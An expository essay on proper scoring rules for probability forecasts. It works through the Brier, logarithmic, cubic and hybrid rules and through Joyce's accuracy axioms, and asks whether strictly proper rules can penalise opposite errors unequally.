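# The axioms for scoring probabilistic forecasts, and whether they allow unequal penalties

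## How a probability forecast is scored, and what the axioms are for

A scoring rule is a function that assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. If a weather service announces a 70 per cent chance of rain, the rule converts the 0.7 and the actual weather, wet or dry, into a number, where lower is better. Meteorologists have graded forecasts this way since 1950, and the practice has spread well beyond the weather. For example, the public forecasting site Good Judgement Open evaluates its users' forecasts with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

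Almost any function fits this bare definition of a scoring rule, so anyone who uses one needs a way to tell a good rule from a bad one. Statisticians want a rule under which forecasters expect to score best by reporting their honest probabilities. A line of philosophers beginning with James M. Joyce in 1998 instead wants a measure of how far a person's probabilities lie from the truth, and they write down axioms that any such measure should satisfy. The two demands overlap less than one might expect. Neither immediately settles whether a rule may penalize one kind of error more heavily than another. This matters in practice because, for example, few people who live by a river think a false flood warning is as bad as a missed flood.

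### Expected penalties and honest reports

For a single yes-or-no event, a scoring rule consists of two curves. The first, s(b,1), is the penalty for stating probability b when the event happens, and the second, s(b,0), is the penalty when it does not. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn W. Brier, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. So s(b,1) = (1 − b)² and s(b,0) = b².

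The forecaster has to speak before she knows which curve will apply. She does have a credence, though, meaning the probability she actually believes, and she can use it to average over the two possibilities. If her credence is p and she reports q, her expected penalty is

p × s(q,1) + (1 − p) × s(q,0).

If her credence in rain is 0.7 and her employer uses the Brier score, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, the expected penalty rises to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. It is also 0.25 if she is overly cautious and reports 0.5. In general, the expected penalty for reporting q is 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², which is smallest when q is 0.7. The remaining 0.21 comes from her uncertainty about the weather, and she can't reduce it by changing her report.

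A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster always minimises her expected penalty by reporting her actual credence, whatever it is. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, describe a proper rule as one that encourages the forecaster to be honest, but this is guaranteed only if the rule is strictly proper. A rule that imposed the same penalty on every report would be useless but still proper, since honesty would do no worse than any other report.

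Some natural-looking rules fail the test. One uses the distance between forecast and truth without squaring it. The same forecaster then faces an expected penalty of 0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps falling as q rises. Her expected penalty is 0.42 if she reports her true belief and 0.30 if she reports that rain is certain, so she does best to report certainty. The rule therefore rewards overconfidence, which means stating probabilities nearer 0 or 1 than is warranted. Cubing the distance has the opposite fault. Her expected penalty is then lowest when she reports about 0.60, which gives her a reason to hedge, that is, to report a more moderate probability than she believes in order to lower that penalty. *Accuracy and Coherence* (Joyce, 2009) points out that the square is the only power of the distance that is strictly proper.

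### Five rules side by side

Joyce's 2009 paper is also the source of two rules with unequal penalties. The table compares them with three more familiar rules. Its last two columns give the penalties for equal errors in opposite directions: stating 0.9 for an event that doesn't happen, and stating 0.1 for one that does.

| Rule | s(b,1) | s(b,0) | State 0.9, event fails | State 0.1, event happens |
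|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − b)² | b² | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Logarithmic | −ln b | −ln(1 − b) | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| Absolute-value | 1 − b | b | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cubic | (1 − b)³ | (3b² − 2b³)/2 | 0.486 | 0.729 |
| Hybrid | 1 − b | −b − ln(1 − b) | 1.403 | 0.9 |

The first three rules penalize mistakes in either direction equally. Under the cubic rule, the penalty for forecasting 0.1 when the event happens is 50% larger than the penalty for forecasting 0.9 when it doesn't. The hybrid rule instead penalizes the mistaken 0.9 more heavily, by over 50%.

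The penalties in different rows are not comparable. Waghmare and Ziegel note that multiplying a rule by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change which report is best, so the 2.303 in the logarithmic row does not make that rule harsher than Brier's in any sense that matters to an honest forecaster. For the same reason, the table can subtract 1 from the hybrid's second branch, which Joyce prints as (1 − b) − ln(1 − b). In Joyce's version, a forecaster who said 0 and was right would still receive a penalty of 1. After the subtraction, every rule in the table gives a perfect forecast a penalty of zero, so the two columns can be compared fairly.

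All of the five rules except the absolute-value rule are strictly proper. A rule can therefore penalise opposite mistakes unequally without giving forecasters a reason to misreport their credences. Under both the cubic and hybrid rules, the forecaster with credence 0.7 minimises her expected penalty by reporting 0.7, but the rules differ in how much other reports increase it. Under the cubic rule, reporting 0.9 increases her expected penalty by 0.010 and reporting 0.5 increases it by 0.026. Under the hybrid rule, the increases are 0.130 and 0.047.

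### Forecast verification

The demand for honest reports grew out of a dispute among meteorologists. Brier (1950), of the United States Weather Bureau, wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. One major objection was that the forecasts with the best scores might not be the most useful. A forecaster could find it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect his score than to predict the weather, and he would end up "hedging" or "playing the system". (Brier used "hedging" for any forecast adjusted to suit the score, but this report uses it only for moving a forecast towards the middle.) He wanted a scheme that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way, and he thought probability forecasts made one possible.

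Brier's own score adds up the squared errors for every category, rain and no rain alike, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the single-event version in the table. He tried it on ten actual forecasts, which scored 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another, but knew that frequency in advance and said 0.3 every time, would have scored 0.42. One who relied on a climatological figure of 0.2 would have scored 0.44. Brier wrote that a little experience would convince a forecaster who hoped to beat the system by using only zeros and ones that he was "fooling nobody but himself".

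Brier also compared stated probabilities with outcomes in a series of 85 rain forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which he gives a probability of 0.7 happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other value. These forecasts were not calibrated. It rained half the time when the stated chance of rain was 0.80 or more, 40 per cent of the time when it was between 0.60 and 0.79, and 10 per cent of the time when it was between 0.20 and 0.39. In each of these ranges the forecasts overstated the chance of rain. Overstatement is overconfidence at the top of the scale, but lower down it is underconfidence, since a forecaster who says 0.3 when the right figure is 0.1 is not confident enough that the day will be dry. The distinction between overstatement and overconfidence matters once overstating a probability and understating it carry different penalties.

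Calibration is worth having, but it is a poor substitute for a score. The imaginary forecaster who said 0.3 on each of Brier's ten occasions was perfectly calibrated, but his score was more than twice as bad as that of the real forecasts. Brier likewise concluded that one also has to know how often a forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1, because the most useful forecasts are usually there.

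The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule soon after, in a 1952 paper based on a September 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society (reprinted as Good (1992), *Rational Decisions*). Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of propriety to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, the designer of the programming language Lisp. By 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage was using proper scoring rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, and philosophers then became interested in the subject.

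### From lost money to lost accuracy

Savage and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti imagined a game. A miser, who wants only money, receives a dollar and must state a number for each proposition on a list. When the truth comes out, she pays back part of the dollar, in proportion to the average squared distance between her numbers and the truth-values. Suppose she states 0.6 for rain and 0.2 for no rain, which add up to 0.8 instead of the 1 that the laws of probability require. She pays 10 cents if it rains and 50 cents if it stays dry. Had she stated 0.7 and 0.3, she would have paid 9 cents or 49 cents, one cent less in either case. De Finetti proved that for any set of numbers that breaks the laws of probability, there is another set that obeys them and with which she would pay back less in every possible case. Because the squared-distance rule is strictly proper, a miser who minimises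 her expected loss will state her real credences, so the result applies to what she believes as well as to what she says.

Many philosophers found this irrelevant. A person whose beliefs lose her money has a practical problem, and Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara objected in 1979 that the financial losses have no bearing on whether the beliefs are true. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, accepted the objection and set out to defend probabilism without appealing to money. Probabilism is the doctrine that rational credences obey the laws of probability: logical truths get credence 1, no credence is negative, and the credence that at least one of several incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a truth-value, which is better the closer it is to the actual value. A believer should want accurate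 estimates for the same reasons that she should want to believe truths and not falsehoods.

This creates a difficulty that de Finetti and Savage did not have. They could pick any penalty they liked, because a miser will try to avoid any loss of money. Joyce could not. If his function failed to measure inaccuracy, nobody who cared about accuracy would have a reason to keep it low, and a proof about it would prove nothing about rational belief. The axioms are there to close that gap. Joyce does not single out one correct measure, and he allows that the notion of accuracy may be too vague for there to be one. He lists properties that every reasonable measure must share and then argues from those alone. There are six:

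- Structure: inaccuracy is never negative, changes continuously with the credences, and grows without limit as any credence does.
- Extensionality: inaccuracy depends on nothing except the credences and the truth-values of the propositions.
- Dominance: if one credence moves closer to the truth and the others stay put, inaccuracy goes down.
- Normality: inaccuracy depends only on the distances between credences and truth-values.
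- Weak Convexity: if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate than either.
- Symmetry: if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, a compromise that favours the first is exactly as inaccurate as the mirror-image compromise that favours the second.

Only some of these axioms are close to truisms about closeness. Dominance is substantive, since it excludes calibration as a measure of accuracy. Joyce gives an example with four propositions, two true and two false. Credences of 1/2 in all four are perfectly calibrated. Credences of 1 in both truths, and of 1/10 and 0 in the falsehoods, are not quite calibrated, although each is closer to the truth. Normality is the axiom that the cubic and hybrid rules break, because the two mistakes in the table are both 0.9 from the truth but have different penalties.

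Joyce proved that if a measure of inaccuracy satisfies all six axioms, then for every set of credences that violates the laws of probability, there is another set that obeys them and is strictly less inaccurate in every possible world. This is de Finetti's result with accuracy in place of money. For example, a person with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain can know, without checking the weather, that some other pair of credences is closer to the truth.

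Propriety is not among the six axioms, and Joyce had a reason to leave it out. Roger Rosenkrantz argued in 1981 from the premise that rational people minimise their expected inaccuracy. Joyce replied that an expectation only makes sense for someone whose credences already obey the laws of probability, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. His example is a person who has credence 1/3 in each of three exclusive possibilities but credence 3/4 that one of the last two holds. Rosenkrantz's principles give her two different best credences for the first possibility, 1/3 if she counts three cases and 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 3/4), about 0.31, if she treats the last two as one. Without independent support for the principles, one could blame this conflict on them as easily as on her.

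The six axioms do not guarantee propriety either. Joyce states that they hold for any weighted sum of squared errors, and for any continuous, strictly increasing function of such a sum, such as its square root. If a forecaster reports q for rain and 1 − q for no rain, and the two errors have equal weights that add up to 1, this square root equals the distance between q and the truth. That is the absolute-value rule, under which the forecaster with credence 0.7 does best to claim certainty. The theorem still holds, because certainty of rain and zero credence in no rain obey the laws of probability. But a weather service that checked its scoring rule only against Joyce's axioms could end up rewarding its forecasters for exaggerating.

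In 2009 Joyce wrote that his six axioms from 1998 were "not all well justified" and were much stronger than his result required, so the fact that he included an axiom is not by itself a reason to impose it on a scoring rule.

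## Checking for continuity and finite penalties: the Structure axiom

Structure, the first axiom on Joyce's 1998 list, requires inaccuracy to be non-negative and continuous, and to go to infinity as any credence does. Joyce defends it in only one sentence, calling it a weak requirement that "should be uncontroversial" because accuracy is a matter of closeness to the truth.

All three clauses come from that comparison with distance. Inaccuracy is never negative because nothing can be closer to the truth than zero distance. It is continuous because a small change in a credence should not change its accuracy much. It grows without limit because a credence can move further and further from the truth.

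The last clause lets a credence go to infinity because Joyce's 1998 paper allows credences to be any real numbers, including 1.4 and −0.4, and not just those from 0 to 1. The laws of probability rule out such credences, and his measure has to score them before he can argue that they are less accurate than they need to be.

His proof also uses them. For the person with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain, with inaccuracy measured by squared distance, Joyce first finds the nearest pair that obeys the laws of probability, (0.7, 0.3). Continuity guarantees that a nearest pair exists. For each outcome, he then draws a straight line from the outcome through the nearest pair and beyond it, until the line reaches a point as far from her credences as the outcome is. Unlimited growth guarantees that the line reaches such a point. If the day is dry, the outcome is (0, 1) and the point is (1.4,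 −0.4). The proof requires a penalty for those credences even if nobody holds them.

### Applying the axiom literally

The Brier score satisfies the Structure axiom because its two curves, (1 − b)² and b², are never negative, have no jumps and grow without limit in both directions.

The logarithmic rule fails Structure because its penalty for a truth, −ln b, is infinite at 0 and undefined below 0, and its penalty for a falsehood, −ln(1 − b), is infinite at 1 and undefined above 1. In his 2009 paper, Joyce writes the rule with an absolute value inside the logarithm, which gives penalties for credences below 0 and above 1, but not sensible ones. A credence of 2 in a truth gets a penalty of −0.69, lower than the penalty of 0 for a credence of 1, and the penalty keeps falling as the credence rises.

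Another common rule, the spherical rule, fails for a different reason. Its penalties are

s(b,1) = 1 − b/√(b² + (1 − b)²) and s(b,0) = 1 − (1 − b)/√(b² + (1 − b)²).

For credences between 0 and 1, these penalties also run from 0 to 1. Beyond that range they level off. As a credence in a falsehood grows, its penalty approaches but never exceeds 1.707, so the rule violates the clause about growth.

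| Rule | Structure as stated in 1998 | Largest penalty for credences from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | passes | 1 |
| Absolute-value, as a distance | passes | 1 |
| Logarithmic | fails: infinite at 0 and 1 | infinite |
| Spherical | fails: penalties level off | 1 |
| Cubic | fails: penalties negative above 1 | 1 |
| Hybrid | fails: infinite at 1 | infinite |

The axiom works poorly as a test because it rejects four strictly proper rules but keeps the absolute-value rule, which rewards exaggeration. Most of the failures don't matter in practice, because they concern credences that no forecaster can submit. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2009), in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, study forecasts that break the laws of probability, but even they admit only numbers between 0 and 1, because many proper rules are undefined outside that range.

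Joyce made the same restriction in 2009 and kept little of Structure. Non-negativity is part of his new definition of a scoring rule, and the clause about growth no longer applies to anything. His main theorem assumes continuity and finite penalties, but he does not require them of every reasonable rule, and he lists the logarithmic and spherical rules among those in common use. When he lists what his 1998 paper required of a reasonable rule, he omits Structure.

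Non-negativity is also easy to satisfy. If a rule's penalties have a lower bound, adding a constant to each curve can move that bound to zero, as with the hybrid rule. Someone checking a rule for practical use therefore only needs to check whether the penalty jumps anywhere and whether it is ever infinite.

### Structure allows unequal penalties

The cubic and hybrid rules both fail the literal test, which might suggest that Structure forbids a rule to treat opposite mistakes differently. It doesn't. The following rule, constructed for this purpose and not taken from the literature, satisfies every clause of the axiom even for credences outside 0 to 1:

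s(b,0) = b²/2 + b⁴/4

s(b,1) = 7/12 − b + b²/2 − b³/3 + b⁴/4

Both curves are polynomials, so they are continuous everywhere. Their slopes are b(1 + b²) and (b − 1)(1 + b²), so the first curve falls until b = 0 and then rises, and the second does the same around b = 1. Each curve is zero at its lowest point and grows without limit on either side. For several propositions, one can add the penalties, and the sum behaves the same way.

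The rule is also strictly proper. If a forecaster with credence p reports b, the slope of her expected penalty is

p(b − 1)(1 + b²) + (1 − p)b(1 + b²) = (b − p)(1 + b²).

The factor 1 + b² is always positive, so the slope is negative when b is below p and positive when b is above p. Her expected penalty is therefore lowest only at b = p.

Yet the penalties are unequal. The penalty for being certain that an event will happen is 0.75 if it doesn't, while the penalty for being certain that it won't happen is 7/12, or about 0.583, if it does. Milder mistakes are also penalized unequally, with a penalty of 0.569 for stating 0.9 when the event doesn't happen and 0.488 for stating 0.1 when it does. The difference comes from the factor 1 + b², which doubles between b = 0 and b = 1, so departing from the honest report adds more to the expected penalty near the top of the scale. For a forecaster with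 credence 0.7, reporting 0.9 adds 0.034 to her expected penalty, and reporting 0.5 adds 0.026.

### What goes wrong when a penalty jumps

The most familiar discontinuous rule is right-or-wrong scoring. A report above 0.5 counts as a yes and a report below 0.5 counts as a no, and the forecaster gets a penalty of 0 if she is right and 1 if she is wrong. Reports of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same penalty, although they would lead most people to make different plans. Reports of 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly the same forecast, but their penalties can differ by 1. Adding an option to abstain, which a later section covers, moves the cut-offs, but the penalty is still constant between them.

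Joyce explains the problem using a distinction between guessing and estimating, which he takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. When people guess how many hits a baseball player will get, only the exact number counts, so a guess of two is as wrong when he gets three as when he gets ten. When they estimate the number, closeness counts, so 3.27 can be a good estimate even though a player can't get 3.27 hits. In Joyce's view credences are estimates, and scoring them only as right or wrong treats them as guesses.

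Right-or-wrong scoring is still proper, but it isn't strictly proper. A forecaster with credence 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.3 for any report above 0.5, including her honest one. Strict propriety fails because the penalty is constant on either side of 0.5, not because it jumps there. If one adds the right-or-wrong penalty to the Brier score, the total still jumps at 0.5, but it is strictly proper. An honest report minimises the expected penalty from both parts, and it is the only report that does so for the Brier part.

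A jump can therefore be harmless for a single forecast, but it does more damage when someone scores several related forecasts together. A set of forecasts is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that if a rule is continuous and strictly proper and adds up the penalties for the separate events, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent rival that dominates it, meaning that the rival's total penalty is lower in every possible case. No other set of forecasts dominates a coherent one.

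Their example has two events, such as heavy rain and rain, where the second must happen if the first does. A forecaster who gives the first event a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.55 is incoherent. A rival gives them 0.6 and 0.9. Under the Brier score, the rival's total penalty is lower in every case: 0.17 against 0.205 if both events happen, 0.37 against 1.105 if only the second does, and 1.17 against 1.205 if neither does.

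Joyce drew much the same conclusion from his six axioms, but here strict propriety replaces most of them. The theorem does not require equal penalties for opposite mistakes. It applies to the cubic, hybrid and polynomial rules as well as to the Brier score, and Predd and colleagues add that each event can have its own proper rule. So a weather service can penalise missed floods more than false alarms and still have a rule under which incoherence is never an advantage.

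Continuity, on the other hand, is hard to give up. If the Brier score is again combined with the right-or-wrong penalty, a forecaster who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.51 to no rain has a total penalty of 1.42 if it rains and 1.60 if it stays dry. Under the Brier score alone, she would do better in both cases with 0.545 and 0.455. Under the combined rule, that change takes her forecast for no rain below the cut-off, and her total on a dry day rises to 2.59. No other coherent pair does better in both cases either. If rain gets more than 0.5, the total is above 2.5 on a dry day, and if it gets less than 0.5, the total is above 2.5 on a wet day. Giving 0.5 to each has a total of 1.50 in both cases, which is worse than her 1.42 if it rains. She can therefore be incoherent even though no coherent forecast is certain to get a lower penalty.

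Schervish and colleagues showed that strictly proper rules with jumps can leave an incoherent forecast without a coherent dominator. They also found a partial repair. If the rule is continuous at the two ends of the scale and forecasters may choose their reports at random, every incoherent forecast has a rival with a lower expected total penalty in every case. In the rain example, suppose the rival reports 0.501 for rain and 0.499 for no rain with probability 0.545, and otherwise swaps the two numbers. Her expected penalty is 1.41 if it rains and 1.59 if it doesn't, slightly lower than the incoherent forecaster's in both cases. The repair works mathematically, but a weather service can't reasonably choose its published forecast at random.

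Later work settled how much continuity the theorem needs. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss, 2021) extended the result to rules that don't add up a separate penalty for each event. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) replaced continuity with the weakest condition under which the result holds.

The condition can be shown on a graph where each coherent forecast is a point whose two coordinates are its total penalty if it rains and its total penalty if it stays dry. Under a continuous rule such as Brier, the points form an unbroken curve. Under the combined rule, they form two separate arcs and a single point at (1.5, 1.5), with gaps between them on the side that faces lower penalties. The incoherent forecast from the example, at (1.42, 1.60), lies just behind one of these gaps, so no coherent forecast dominates it. When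 all penalties are finite, Pruss requires only that there be no such gaps. If there are, one can always assign penalties to incoherent forecasts so that propriety holds but at least one of those forecasts is not dominated.

Some discontinuous rules meet this condition. Pruss starts with a continuous, strictly proper rule with finite penalties and raises the penalty, to any larger number or to infinity, only for forecasters who gave probability zero to what happened. The new rule jumps at probability zero, but incoherent forecasts still have coherent dominators, because at least one of these dominators gives every outcome some probability. A jump in the middle of the probability scale is therefore more worrying than one at its ends.

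### Infinite penalties and clipping

Predd and colleagues allow infinite penalties, so their theorem covers the logarithmic rule. They show that a strictly proper rule can have an infinite penalty only for complete certainty in a falsehood. If stating 0.8 for an event that fails had an infinite penalty, a forecaster whose credence was 0.8 would have an infinite expected penalty for honesty, and no other report could be worse. Joyce's 2009 theorem does not assume propriety, but it assumes finite penalties and so excludes the logarithmic rule. Joyce calls this a serious restriction and conjectures that one could remove it for rules that behave well near the ends of the scale.

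Infinite penalties can be defended. Pruss notes that a person who gives zero credence to something that turns out to be true can't recover by updating on evidence to which she gave a positive probability. In that sense her mistake is infinitely bad, although Pruss does not propose that everyone adopt rules with infinite penalties. Such penalties also give an honest forecaster no reason to misreport, because she risks one only if she reports 0 or 1, which she will do only if she is certain.

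The difficulty arises when penalties are averaged. If a forecaster makes a thousand forecasts and reports 0 for a single event that happens, her average penalty is infinite however good the other 999 were, the same as if she had made that mistake 500 times. She may not even have meant to report 0, since a website that accepts only whole percentages will round 0.3 per cent down to 0.

The usual remedy is clipping, in which the scorer chooses a small number ε and treats every report below ε as ε and every report above 1 − ε as 1 − ε. The largest logarithmic penalty is 4.61 if ε is 0.01 and 6.91 if ε is 0.001. The penalty for a report of 0.5 is 0.69 either way, so one confident mistake can count as much as about seven such reports with the first ε and about ten with the second.

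Clipping keeps the rule continuous and proper, but not strictly proper. If ε is 0.01, then reports of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 all get the same penalty, whatever happens. Suppose an engineer believes that a dam has a 0.001 chance of failing this year. Under the unclipped logarithmic rule, reporting 0.01 adds 0.0067 to her expected penalty, and reporting 0 makes it infinite. After clipping, neither report adds to her expected penalty, so she has no incentive to report 0.001 instead of overstating the risk tenfold or calling the dam perfectly safe. Anyone who clips should therefore set ε below the smallest probability that matters to the people who use the forecasts. Clipping also weakens the dominance theorem. For a continuous rule that is proper but not strictly proper, Predd and colleagues guarantee only that each incoherent forecast has a coherent rival that never does worse, though it may never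 do better.

Squeezing the whole scale, for instance by scoring every report b as 0.01 + 0.98b, also prevents infinite penalties. But it makes the rule improper, even though it may seem fairer than cutting off the ends of the scale. A forecaster with credence 0.9 wants the squeezed number to be 0.9, so she reports 0.908. Anyone whose credence is not 0.5 has a similar reason to exaggerate.

Clipping can also make penalties unequal by accident. If a scorer clips the logarithmic rule at 0.001 and 0.99, the worst penalty is 6.91 for missing an event and 4.61 for a false alarm. The hybrid rule needs clipping only at the top, because its penalty for stating 0 when the event happens is 1. Clipping it at 0.99 limits the penalty for a false alarm to 3.62.

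A scorer who needs finite penalties and wants to keep strict propriety can add a small multiple of the Brier score to the clipped rule, a device Pruss uses in one of his proofs. Or she can use the Brier score alone, which never needs clipping. Neither option helps the engineer much, though. Under the full Brier score, reporting 0.01 instead of 0.001 adds only 0.00008 to her expected penalty, and reporting 0 adds 0.000001.

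## Checking what the penalty may depend on: the Extensionality axiom

Under Joyce's 1998 version of Extensionality, inaccuracy depends only on the credences and on whether the propositions are true. If two people give rain a credence of 0.8 and it rains, their forecasts are equally accurate, even if one studied the radar and the other guessed.

The axiom has a second, stronger version from 2009, and the difference matters to anyone who wants some forecasts to count more than others.

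### The 1998 and 2009 versions

The 1998 version of the axiom has very little mathematical effect. Joyce compares different credences in one fixed list of propositions, and he treats a possible world as just an assignment of truth-values to that list. Any function of credences and possible worlds therefore satisfies the axiom. The axiom does add a philosophical commitment that facts such as the quality of the evidence don't belong in a measure of accuracy.

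This version of Extensionality allows unequal weights. Suppose a weather service forecasts both a flood and drizzle, and multiplies the squared error by 0.9 for the flood and by 0.1 for the drizzle. The two credences and the two truth-values still determine the total penalty, so the scoring rule satisfies the axiom.

The 2009 version also requires two different lists to get the same score if their credences and truth-values match position by position, whatever the propositions are about. The weather service's rule violates this requirement. A forecaster who says 0.2 for a flood that happens and 0.7 for drizzle that doesn't gets a penalty of 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.625. If she says 0.2 for drizzle that happens and 0.7 for a flood that doesn't, her penalty is 0.505.

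Joyce describes the stronger version as requiring the same basic yardstick for all credences. If a rule adds up separate penalties, this yardstick is a single pair of curves, s(b,1) and s(b,0), and the scorer must apply it to every proposition with equal weight. The overall penalty for N propositions is then the average of their N penalties.

Both versions let the penalty depend on whether the event happened, so the two curves can differ. The cubic rule, for example, satisfies both versions, but the 2009 version requires the scorer to use the same rule for every event on the list. A service that used the cubic rule for floods and the hybrid rule for frost would violate the 2009 version but not the 1998 one.

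### Scoring an event together with its negation

In Joyce's 2009 paper, the propositions on a list always form a partition, so exactly one of them is true. A yes-or-no question therefore has two entries, the event and its negation, and the rule scores both. Joyce points out that the 2009 axiom then makes the total symmetric, since the scorer could have listed the two entries in either order.

For a rule that adds up penalties, this takes two lines to check. Suppose a forecaster reports b for rain and 1 − b for no rain, and it rains. Her total is

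s(b,1) + s(1 − b,0).

Now suppose she reports 1 − b for rain and b for no rain, and it stays dry. Her total is

s(1 − b,0) + s(b,1).

The two totals contain the same terms in a different order, so equal mistakes in opposite directions have the same total penalty, however lopsided the two curves are.

The hybrid rule shows how completely the asymmetry can disappear. Its penalties are s(b,1) = 1 − b and s(b,0) = −b − ln(1 − b), so the total when it rains is

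(1 − b) + [−(1 − b) − ln b] = −ln b.

This is the logarithmic score. The cubic rule's total likewise works out to 1.5 × (1 − b)², which is one and a half times the Brier score.

A scorer could easily do this by accident. Suppose she chooses the hybrid rule because she wants to penalize overstatement heavily, and her spreadsheet has columns for rain and no rain. If she applies the rule to both columns and adds the results, she is using the logarithmic rule. She may never notice, because the logarithmic rule is also strictly proper and the scores will look reasonable.

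The asymmetry remains only if she scores a single side of each question. For a language model that states its confidence in its answers, the natural side is "this answer is correct", and the hybrid rule then penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, as she intended. If she instead scores "this answer is wrong", converting the model's 0.9 to 0.1, the rule penalizes underconfidence more.

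Scoring a proposition without its negation is compatible with the 2009 axiom as long as the list contains only propositions of the form "this answer is correct", all with the same curves and weight. But it departs from Joyce's framework of partitions, where ignoring the negation would amount to giving it a weight of zero.

One-sided scoring also needs a list of questions on which "yes" always means the same kind of thing. Flood warnings meet this condition, but a general forecasting site doesn't, because one question might ask whether the incumbent will win and another whether the challenger will. In a two-person race, if a forecaster is 90 per cent sure that the incumbent will win and the incumbent loses, the hybrid penalty is 1.403 if the question names the incumbent and 0.9 if it names the challenger. Such a site should use a symmetric rule or decide which side of each question it will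 score before anyone makes a forecast.

### Importance, informativeness and chance

The 2009 version rules out several factors a scorer might want to consider, though Joyce gives a fair account of the case for including them. Being confident of a specific truth seems a greater achievement than being equally confident of a vague one, so a forecast of rain between three and four o'clock might deserve more credit than a forecast of rain this week. A credence of 0.8 in a truth seems better if the objective chance was 0.7 than if it was 0.2. Being right about something important seems to count for more than being right about something trivial.

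Joyce argues in both papers that these are good qualities for a belief to have, but that they are not part of its accuracy. A specific claim takes more evidence to justify, but this doesn't bring a belief in it any closer to the truth. In 1998 he argued that most objections to Extensionality confuse accuracy with an overall measure of how good a belief is. By 2009 he was less insistent and left readers to decide.

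When events have objective chances, a scorer can usually leave the rule alone. In the long run, a strictly proper rule gives the lowest average penalty to forecasts that match the chances, and the scorer doesn't need to know those chances. If the chance of rain is 0.2 every day, and one forecaster always says 0.8 while another always says 0.2, then on a wet day the first has a Brier penalty of 0.04 and the second 0.64. That looks like a reward for luck, but over many days, wet and dry, the first averages 0.52 and the second 0.16.

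Importance is different, because no amount of averaging will make an unweighted rule care more about floods than about drizzle. A weather service that does care more has a good reason to break the 2009 version of the axiom. It can do so safely if it fixes the weights before the outcomes are known. If event n has weight λₙ, and the forecaster's credence in it is pₙ, her expected total penalty is the sum over all the events of

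λₙ × [pₙ × s(qₙ,1) + (1 − pₙ) × s(qₙ,0)],

where qₙ is her report. Each weight only multiplies its own bracket by a constant. If s is strictly proper and the weight is positive, the bracket is smallest when qₙ = pₙ, whatever the weight is. The events don't have to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

With the weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a forecaster who exaggerates her credence by 0.1 adds 0.009 to her expected penalty for the flood, nine times the 0.001 she adds for the drizzle. She still minimizes her expected penalty for each by reporting her actual credence. If the drizzle had a weight of zero, she could report anything for it without penalty, so the rule would be proper but not strictly proper.

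The weight can depend on anything the scorer knows in advance, such as the season or the number of people who live by the river, but not on the forecast itself. Suppose the service thinks that confident warnings matter most and multiplies each Brier penalty by the stated probability. Forecasters can then avoid any penalty by always reporting 0, even when they expect a flood.

Nor do weights of this kind make missed floods cost more than false alarms. They multiply both curves by the same number, so the ratio between the two penalties stays the same. To change that ratio, the service might try a weight that depends on whether the flood happens, but this usually destroys propriety, as the next section explains. The axiom and propriety therefore disagree about several ways of varying the penalty:

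| What varies | 1998 version | 2009 version | Is the rule proper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two curves differ from each other | allows | allows | yes, if the curves fit together, as in the cubic and hybrid rules |
| Each event has its own weight, fixed in advance | allows | forbids | yes, if the unweighted rule is |
| Each event has its own pair of curves | allows | forbids | yes, if each pair is |
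| The weight depends on whether the event happens | allows | allows, if it is the same for every event | usually not |

The 2009 version of Extensionality forbids two harmless things and allows a harmful one. It may describe accuracy correctly, but a scorer who wants honest forecasts should not rely on it.

### Closeness to the truth

The most persistent objection to Extensionality is that it ignores how close a false belief is to the truth. In Joyce's own example, Copernicus is as confident that the earth's orbit is circular as Kepler is that it is elliptical. Both are wrong, since the moon and the other planets pull the earth slightly off an ellipse. Extensionality counts the two beliefs as equally inaccurate, even though Kepler's is closer to the truth.

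Joyce replies that Kepler's advantage lies in his other beliefs. Someone who thinks the orbit is an ellipse will also believe many truths that someone who thinks it is a circle will not, such as that the earth's average distance from the sun varies with the seasons. Kepler's beliefs are therefore less inaccurate in total, without the rule measuring how close a falsehood is to the truth.

In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, the philosopher Oddie tested this reply on a small example. Tomorrow will be either hot or cold and either rainy or dry, which makes four possibilities. Suppose it will in fact be hot and rainy. One forecaster is certain that it will be hot and dry, which is one mistake. Another is certain that it will be cold and dry, which is two. The four possibilities yield fifteen propositions, such as "it will be hot" and "it will be hot or dry". If all fifteen count equally, the two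 forecasters tie, because each is wrong about eight and right about seven. The second forecaster is right about some propositions that the first gets wrong, such as "it will be hot if and only if it is rainy".

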